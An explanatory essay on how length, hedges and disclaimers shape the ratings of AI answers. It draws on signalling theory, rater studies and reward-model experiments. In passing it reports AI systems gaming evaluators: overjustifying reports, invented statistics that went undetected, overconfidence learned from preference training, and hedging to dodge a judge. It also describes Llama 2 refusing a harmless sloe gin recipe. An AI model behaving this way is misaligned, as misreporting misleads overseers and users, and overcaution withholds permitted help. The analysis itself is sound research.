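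Suppose a coding agent fixes a bug in how a program displays dates. It changes four lines, runs the tests and writes a two-page report that nobody requested. The working fix is worth 10 points to the user, but without any report the user would value it at only 6. One line linking to the test results would convince the user that the fix works, and the time spent reading it would subtract 0.1 points. The two-page report is just as convincing, but reading it subtracts 2 points.

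| Report | J | J_obs | E− |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| One line | 9.9 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Two pages | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Compared with no report, the one-line and two-page reports are both overjustification, because each lowers J and E−. Compared with the one-line report, the two-page report lowers J but does not lower E− further, so the extra text isn't overjustification by this comparison. It doesn't earn a higher rating either. If training still favoured the two-page report, the reason would have to be something else, such as a preference for length or a mistaken belief that the agent had done more.

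These figures don't measure what the user does next. Someone who gets no report might spend ten minutes testing the fix. If a line about the tests saves those ten minutes, it raises J and isn't overjustification. To show that the extra length hurts users, a study would have to follow them long enough to see whether they read the reports, relied on them and finished their work sooner.

Verbosity settings could provide simpler evidence. Some models already have them, and *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* tested such models with the controls on and off. If most users chose shorter reports once they knew about the setting, the default reports were probably not worth the extra time they took to read. If users kept the long reports after trying both, that would suggest they valued the text, though some people never change a default.

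### When a costly act is informative

Extra text can be worth having if it helps readers judge which answers to trust. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence published a model of how a costly act can convey this kind of information. His main example was education. A degree can show an employer that an applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able people would find it too hard to be worth getting.

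Suppose a client is willing to pay an expert 10 points more than a novice, but can't tell them apart except by an essay. Writing the essay costs an expert 6 points of effort and a novice 14. The expert gains 4 points by writing it. The novice would lose 4 and doesn't write one, so the client can safely assume that whoever sends an essay is an expert. For a benefit *b* and writing costs *c*, the essay separates them when

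$$c_{\text{expert}} < b < c_{\text{novice}}$$

An essay that is harder for the novice helps the client only if the expert finds it worth writing and the novice doesn't. Both would write it if the novice lost only 9 points by doing so, and neither would if the expert lost 12. If a language model cut the loss to 0.1 points for both, everyone would send an essay. With equal numbers of experts and novices, the client would then have a 50% chance of choosing correctly, the same as without essays.

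Something similar seems to have happened to job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. They used a language model to measure how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the worker spent applying.

Before language models were common, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by $26. Most prices were between $30 and $250, so employers valued tailoring highly. Tailoring was useful to them because it took effort, and that effort predicted whether the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers paid much less attention to tailoring, and it no longer predicted who would complete the job. Among proposals written with the platform's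 own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated the earlier market without any written signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often. They assumed that proposals become completely uninformative and that nothing else changes, so the real effect may be smaller.

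Generating another 300 tokens takes a chatbot about as much computation for a wrong answer as for a right one. The penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model doesn't depend on whether the text is true either. So producing a longer answer has no built-in disadvantage that would keep wrong answers short.

Readers can make false details less rewarding than true ones by checking what they read. Suppose a true detail always earns an answer 10 points, while a false one earns 10 if the reader doesn't check it and loses 20 if the reader does. If readers check half of all details, a false one earns 5 − 10 = −5 points on average, so training discourages it. If they check only one in ten, it earns 9 − 2 = 7 points, compared with 10 for a true one, so training encourages both. At one in three, a false detail earns nothing on average. A link to a source or a test that the reader can run makes checking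 easier, so either can be informative when a longer explanation is not. The invented economic statistics in the study by Wen and colleagues succeeded because the evaluator didn't detect that they were false.

### Who pays for the evidence

In their interview, Filan compared overjustification to costly signalling, and to virtue signalling in its original sense, in which people give something up to demonstrate a virtue they really have. Emmons replied that he and his co-authors had not consciously taken inspiration from economics. He thought different fields had probably arrived at the same phenomenon independently.

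Emmons saw a possible difference between overjustification and signalling in economics, where the sender bears the loss from sending the signal. In overjustification, the human bears the loss, while the agent benefits from a higher rating. The algorithm only maximises the rating, so the agent loses nothing by its own objective, though Emmons acknowledged that one could say it also loses because it fails at the task its designers had in mind.

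In Spence's model, the effort of writing the essay makes it believable because it stops novices from writing one. The effort of reading doesn't stop anyone from writing. In the NumPy example, the evaluator believes the long printout because a failed installation can't produce it, not because it takes time to read. Developers can therefore reduce the reader's effort without making the evidence less convincing, for instance by replacing the printout with one reliable line. But reducing the sender's effort can make a signal worthless, as it did for tailored proposals.

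Filan argued that the agent has to show it hasn't hidden anything bad, because an evaluator who suspects it has will give it a lower rating. On this view, overjustification is a drawback of being reasonably suspicious, and people could avoid it only if they didn't have to worry about deception. Emmons agreed that it was a drawback of caution, and added that the agent may also have to show its work because it is still learning what people want. He saw this as more of a trade-off than a new danger.

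As in the NumPy example, a suspicious evaluator ends up with an agent that overjustifies, and a trusting one with an agent that deceives. Filan pointed out that both are then wrong about the agent they helped train. It is hard to find a belief that matches the agent it produces, and Emmons said he and his co-authors had thought about treating the choice of belief as a move in a game.

In the equilibrium of Spence's model, employers' beliefs about the people who send a signal are correct on average, so employers would stop rewarding a signal that everyone could send at no cost. Lang and colleagues instead let the evaluator hold any belief, which stays fixed during training. Their theory can therefore describe a reader who keeps trusting long answers after length has stopped being informative, which Spence's model can't do in equilibrium.

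### Why readers still take length for effort

People judge quality by effort in many settings. *The Effort Heuristic* (Kruger et al., 2004) reported that people rated poems and paintings more highly when they believed the works had taken longer to make. *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) showed that people can prefer a website that makes them wait but shows the work it is doing to one that delivers the same results instantly. The preference for slower answers among Scale AI's users could have a similar explanation.

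Judging text by its length made sense when a person had to write it. Three pages took longer to write than three lines, and someone who knew nothing about a subject would struggle to fill three pages. A chatbot can write that much on almost anything in seconds, but readers may still judge text by its length without thinking.

Employers adapted when a similar rule, favoring tailored cover letters, stopped working. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) also used data from Freelancer.com, which introduced its AI writing tool to only some workers at first. Access to the tool made cover letters better tailored to the jobs. But the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers began to rely more on workers' histories, which a language model can't improve. The change was immediate, and it was larger among experienced employers.

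People who compare chatbots on Arena show no comparable sign of change, as the effect of length on their votes hardly moved between August 2024 and April 2025. One reason may be that employers find out about their mistakes, for example when a programmer they hired delivers a program that doesn't work, while an Arena voter who chooses a wrong answer may never learn that it was wrong. Cui and colleagues' finding about experienced employers fits this explanation, since those employers had more opportunities to learn.

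The comparison is limited because the job studies measured how well an application matched the job, not its length. Arena voters may also keep preferring long answers because those answers are often better, in which case they have no mistake to correct. An experiment could test the role of feedback by telling some voters, after each vote, which answer contained errors. If their preference for length declined over time while other voters' stayed the same, lack of feedback would partly explain why voters keep preferring long answers.

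### Longer answers from unsure models

Length would be a misleading signal if models wrote more when they knew less. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, found this pattern in 14 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The researchers asked questions with correct answers of about three words at most, and told the models to answer as concisely as possible, in a single phrase if they could. They counted any answer of more than three tokens as verbose.

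The wordy answers avoided a direct answer in several ways. When asked for the size of a dataset that contained 3,029 items, one model wrote that it was very large. When asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, another listed a pig, a donkey and a rabbit, apparently to increase the chance of including the correct answer, which was bunny costumes. Others repeated part of the question or added unrequested details.

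The researchers scored each response by the share of the correct answer's words it contained. The table shows scores averaged over all 14 models.

| Questions about | Concise answers | Verbose answers |
|---|---|---|
| Research papers | 62.8% | 42.4% |
| Several long documents | 50.5% | 41.9% |
| Books and film scripts | 39.0% | 29.7% |
| A fact hidden among 30 documents | 54.6% | 45.3% |
| Exam subjects | 65.8% | 53.1% |

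This scoring method favours wordy answers because extra words give them more chances to match, but they still scored lower in every category. The gap was about 15 percentage points for GPT-4o. There were exceptions, such as Claude 3 Haiku, whose verbose answers scored 9 points higher on the questions about several long documents. More capable models had smaller gaps on some question sets, but not on the exam subjects or the hidden facts.

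Zhang and colleagues also measured uncertainty directly in four of the models. For open models, they used the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, and for a closed one, how much its answers varied when the question was repeated. Uncertainty rose with length in all four. An uncertain model spreads probability more evenly across possible next words instead of concentrating it on the one that answers the question, so it may start with a safe word, such as one from the question. A sentence that starts this way usually needs more than three words, which makes the answer longer.

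The wordiness may not cause the errors, since a hard question can make an answer both longer and less accurate. But the cause doesn't matter to a reader deciding whether to trust the answer. In these experiments, length was a reason to trust an answer less, yet participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues trusted longer explanations more.

The result may not extend to ordinary chatbot answers. The models were told to be brief, so a long answer had already partly failed the task, and the lengths differed on the scale of three words versus ten, not one paragraph versus five. When nobody asks for brevity, a model may write more about subjects it knows well. In Kabir and colleagues' study of programming questions, ChatGPT's answers to popular questions were wordier and more often correct. Both studies also compared answers to different questions, whereas a voter in a comparison chooses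 between two answers to the same question.

When length increases with uncertainty, it fits overjustification especially poorly, because overjustification requires good work that the reader can't see. A model that lists three animals because it can't identify the right one has no such work to show. A reader who mistakes the list for thoroughness will overrate the answer, which raises E+ and leaves E− unchanged.

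## Caveats and hedging

Longer explanations made readers more confident in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, but some ways of lengthening an answer can make readers less confident. Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and a chatbot replies, "About ten minutes." It could add three kinds of caveat:

| Caveat | Answer |
|---|---|
| Statement of doubt | About ten minutes, but I'm not sure of the time. |
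| General disclaimer | About ten minutes. I'm an AI language model and not a food safety expert, so please check important information. |
| List of exceptions | About ten minutes. The time can vary with the size of the egg, its starting temperature, your altitude, your pan and your stove. |

The statement of doubt concerns one claim, and it helps the reader if the chatbot makes such statements more often when it is wrong. The disclaimer could follow any answer about food, so it doesn't help the reader judge whether this one is right. The list of exceptions is useful to a cook in the mountains, where water boils at a lower temperature, but to most other readers it mainly shows that the chatbot has been careful.

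### How each caveat changes the two errors

Expressing doubt about a wrong answer lowers the overestimation error E+, while expressing doubt about a right answer raises the underestimation error E−. Overjustification requires E− to fall. Suppose a chatbot is right 60% of the time, and right answers are worth 10 points and wrong ones 0. Readers give a plain answer a 60% chance of being right and a doubtful one 20%. The table does not include the moment it takes to read the extra words.

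| Answers with a statement of doubt | J | J_obs | E+ | E− |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| All | 6 | 2 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Only wrong ones | 6 | 4.4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Only wrong ones, and readers know it | 6 | 6.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Expressing doubt only about wrong answers makes the ratings more accurate but lowers J_obs from 6 to 4.4. Training on those ratings would teach the chatbot to stop expressing doubt, so the theory predicts that it would express too little doubt in this example.

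In the last row, readers have noticed the pattern and give plain answers a 90% chance of being right. E− now falls as well. This would be overjustification only if J also fell, but J should rise if readers look up the doubtful answers instead of acting on them.

A disclaimer could be overjustification if it made readers value the chatbot's good answers more, because the chatbot seemed responsible, but took more time to read than it was worth. The same disclaimer would also make a bad answer look better, which raises E+. If the disclaimer instead makes readers trust every answer less, it raises E− and lowers the rating.

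The list of exceptions comes closest to overjustification. A model that has taken altitude into account can show this by mentioning altitude, which may convince a reader who doubted the bare "ten minutes". For a reader at sea level, J falls slightly because the rest of the list is useless. But a chatbot can write such a list without having considered any of the exceptions.

### Doubt that helps people decide

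Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how people respond to an AI's expressions of doubt in a trivia game about obscure capital cities. An AI agent called Marvin answered each question, and participants chose whether to rely on its answer or look it up later. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking it up scored nothing. Half of the answers were wrong, so always relying on Marvin would have scored about zero.

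When Marvin sounded certain about right answers and doubtful about wrong ones, participants made the correct choice 97% of the time. Over 50 rounds, that accuracy yields close to the maximum of 25 points, so Marvin's well-placed doubt made them better off.

In another version, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants chose correctly 76% of the time in those rounds and only 86% in the later ones, even though Marvin's wording was accurate again by then. When Marvin instead expressed doubt about five right answers, the figures were 66% and 98%. Misplaced confidence therefore had a more lasting effect than misplaced doubt. Each version had only 25 participants, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth to remove people who weren't trying, which may have made the results look better.

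In a separate test, participants relied on statements that expressed neither certainty nor doubt about 90% of the time, as often as they relied on statements that claimed certainty.

A real model's uncertainty doesn't match its errors exactly. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) compared hedges placed on every wrong turn and no others with hedges based on the system's own uncertainty. With the perfectly placed hedges, people accepted 34% of wrong turns instead of 59%, and their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed, as would be expected if only E+ fell. When the system used its own uncertainty, 13 of its 42 hedges fell on correct turns, and none of the effects was statistically significant.

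Hedges that help users can also make an answer less appealing. According to *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a 2024 experiment by Kim and others added hedges such as "I'm not sure" to answers in a search tool. Users answered more accurately, but they had less confidence in the model's answers and were less willing to act on them.

### What raters choose

Participants interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) all agreed that it was important to know how sure a chatbot is. One took high confidence to mean that the system had double-checked its answer. Such a reader would take a confident tone as a sign of checking even if the model had done none.

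Raters slightly disfavour answers that express doubt. In four sets of preference pairs, including WebGPT's and Anthropic's, Zhou and colleagues found expressions of doubt in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of preferred ones. In direct comparisons, answers with expressions of doubt won 9% less often than plain ones. Claims of certainty also lost slightly more often to plain statements.

Length can't easily explain this result. In both WebGPT's and Anthropic's data, the longer answer won more often, and longer answers have more room for hedges, so hedges should have been more common among the preferred answers. But the hedged answers may have been wrong more often. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models to express their certainty on exam questions, answers that expressed doubt were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for those that expressed certainty. Raters who rejected hedged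 answers only because they were wrong would produce the same pattern.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied tone directly by telling five models to answer either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively. They hid these instructions from the raters. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked a smaller sample themselves as experts. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

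| Instruction | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The experts found the most errors in the assertive answers and the fewest in the cautious ones, while the crowdworkers found the opposite. An assertive tone therefore seems to raise E+, and a cautious one to lower it. The experts checked only about 60 answers in each style, so their percentages are imprecise. They also knew the purpose of the study.

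A separate group of crowdworkers rated overall quality and gave the cautious answers the lowest scores. Across all answers, quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness. The crowdworkers also preferred longer answers, up to the point where repetition became a problem. But the instruction to be cautious also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, so some of the low ratings must reflect a lack of help in the answers rather than their tone.

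### Judge models and reward models

Tests on models can change the hedge while keeping the rest of the answer the same. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to answers and gave judge models a reference answer to check them against. GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of the correct answers that GPT-4 had written, but 73.7% of the same answers with a hedge. The rate fell from 95.0% to 47.8% for Llama-3-8B and from 94.8% to 91.8% for Llama-3-70B, but rose from 86.5% to 88.5% for GPT-4 Turbo.

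Nine people did the same task, and hedging barely affected their accuracy, which was 87.3% on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. The researchers asked them whether an answer matched the reference, not which answer they would rather receive, so these results don't show that people are indifferent to hedging.

A judge's bias against expressions of doubt can reverse a ranking. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o won 58.6% of comparisons with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. With expressions of doubt added to its answers, GPT-4o won 22.8%.

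Reward models also penalise expressions of doubt. Zhou and colleagues tested a reward model trained on the four datasets they examined. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain replies an average score of 4.03, replies that claimed certainty 0.82, and replies that expressed doubt −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and doubtful replies means that a rater would choose the plain reply more than 99% of the time. The preference in the training data was much weaker, so the reward model seems to have exaggerated it, much as other reward models exaggerated a preference for length.

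In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the same 2023 DeBERTa reward model and four newer ones on length and doubt. They measured how often each model scored a right answer above a wrong one, then made the right answer about three times as long or added the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to it. The table shows the change in percentage points. The length results are from school mathematics questions, and the doubt results are averages across four sets of questions.

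| Reward model | Right answer made longer | Right answer hedged |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | −9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −27.1 |

DeBERTa rewarded length and penalised expressions of doubt. The newer models penalised both, because their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length and had overcorrected. They had apparently made no similar correction for doubt. All five models usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it was hedged, except AllenAI-Llama-8B on one of the four sets.

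Fein and colleagues removed most of this penalty. They compared each reward model's internal activity on hedged and plain versions of the same answers, and used the average difference as a direction representing hedging. When they removed this direction from the model's activity before it calculated a score, the penalty fell below 2 points in every model, and average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. The penalty therefore did little to help the models recognise good answers. After the removal, the models tended to prefer plain answers when they could judge a question correctly and hedged answers when they could not.

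Expressing doubt usually lowers an answer's score, whereas length has often raised it. The evidence is strong for reward models and most of the judge models tested, because the researchers changed little besides the hedge. It is weaker for people, whose preference against hedging is small in the existing data and could partly reflect hedged answers being worse. These results don't extend to vagueness, which Bharadwaj and colleagues tested separately, because a vague answer can still sound certain.

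### Scoring that encourages or discourages doubt

Some models may avoid doubt for reasons that have nothing to do with raters. In training on questions with checkable answers, developers often give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 10% chance of being right then expects 0.1 points from guessing and none from admitting that it doesn't know. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) proposes taking away λ points for a wrong answer and giving 0 for "I don't know". Guessing then pays only if the chance *c* of being right satisfies

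$$c - \lambda(1-c) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad c > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, the model should answer when it is more than 50% sure, and with λ = 100, when it is more than 99% sure. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) still has the model answer but also has it state its confidence, and adds a score for how well that confidence matches the result. A wrong answer lowers the score more if the model was sure of it.

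*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models trained on preferences favoured answers with high stated confidence regardless of quality, and that language models were more overconfident after RLHF than before it.

Hedging can also earn undeserved reward if the evaluator checks claims closely. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to describe images and uses a judge to compare the claims in their captions. A model unsure of a coat's colour could write "red or brown" to avoid a definite mistake. The method therefore lowers the reward when a caption contains more hedges than its length justifies. Removing the hedge would not reveal a better answer, because the model is unsure of the colour.

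### The decline of medical disclaimers

Early chatbots were known for sentences that began "As an AI language model". In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) counted similar statements in answers to medical questions. They put 500 questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025, and looked for explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or that its answer could not replace professional advice.

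The average share of answers with a disclaimer was 26.3% for 2022, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the 2024 average depends heavily on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had a rate of 57.2%. Disclaimers clearly became less common, but the smoothness of the yearly decline is partly due to which models the researchers chose.

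They report a similar fall in disclaimers for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 average is hard to reconcile with their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which added disclaimers to 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image.

The count excludes advice to see a doctor, so models may have replaced one kind of caution with another. Sharma and colleagues tested the models through APIs, so the count also excludes any standing notice that a developer displays in an app.

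If disclaimers earned higher ratings, continued training on people's preferences should have preserved them. Their decline suggests that they didn't, or that developers removed them for other reasons. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* found no such decline in unnecessary text overall.

### Safety training, written rules and legal caution

Developers can add caveats without any rater preferring them. Safety training can teach a model to treat certain topics as dangerous, a written rule can require a warning, and a company may want one in case a user sues. Each of these causes should produce a different pattern of caveats.

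Safety training is likely to produce caveats on sensitive topics, even when the answer is simple and correct. In an example from Hosking and colleagues, Llama 2 was asked how to make sloe gin, with a system prompt telling it to be safe. It warned that this might be illegal in some places and that some recipes contained toxic ingredients, and it gave no recipe. When told to be assertive, it began to explain the method but still recommended talking to a medical professional before drinking alcohol. The warnings could have come from the system prompt or earlier safety training, but in either case they weren't evidence of a good answer.

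A change in written rules could make caveats disappear suddenly. GPT-4o's rate of disclaimers on mammograms fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to 1.7% in August and zero in November. That looks more like a decision by the developer than a gradual response to raters, although new training data could have had the same effect.

Sharma and colleagues found that, when answering written questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo added disclaimers to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of its answers about medication safety and drug interactions. This fits rules about emotionally sensitive topics better than concern about liability, which should lead to more disclaimers where a mistake could do the most harm. For images, they did find more disclaimers on high-risk cases. They could not determine the cause, because developers don't publish how these safeguards work inside their models.

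The image models that diagnosed more accurately also used fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. Developers may have thought warnings less necessary as accuracy improved, or accuracy may have risen over the same years that disclaimers fell out of use. Neither explanation depends on disclaimers helping raters recognize good work.
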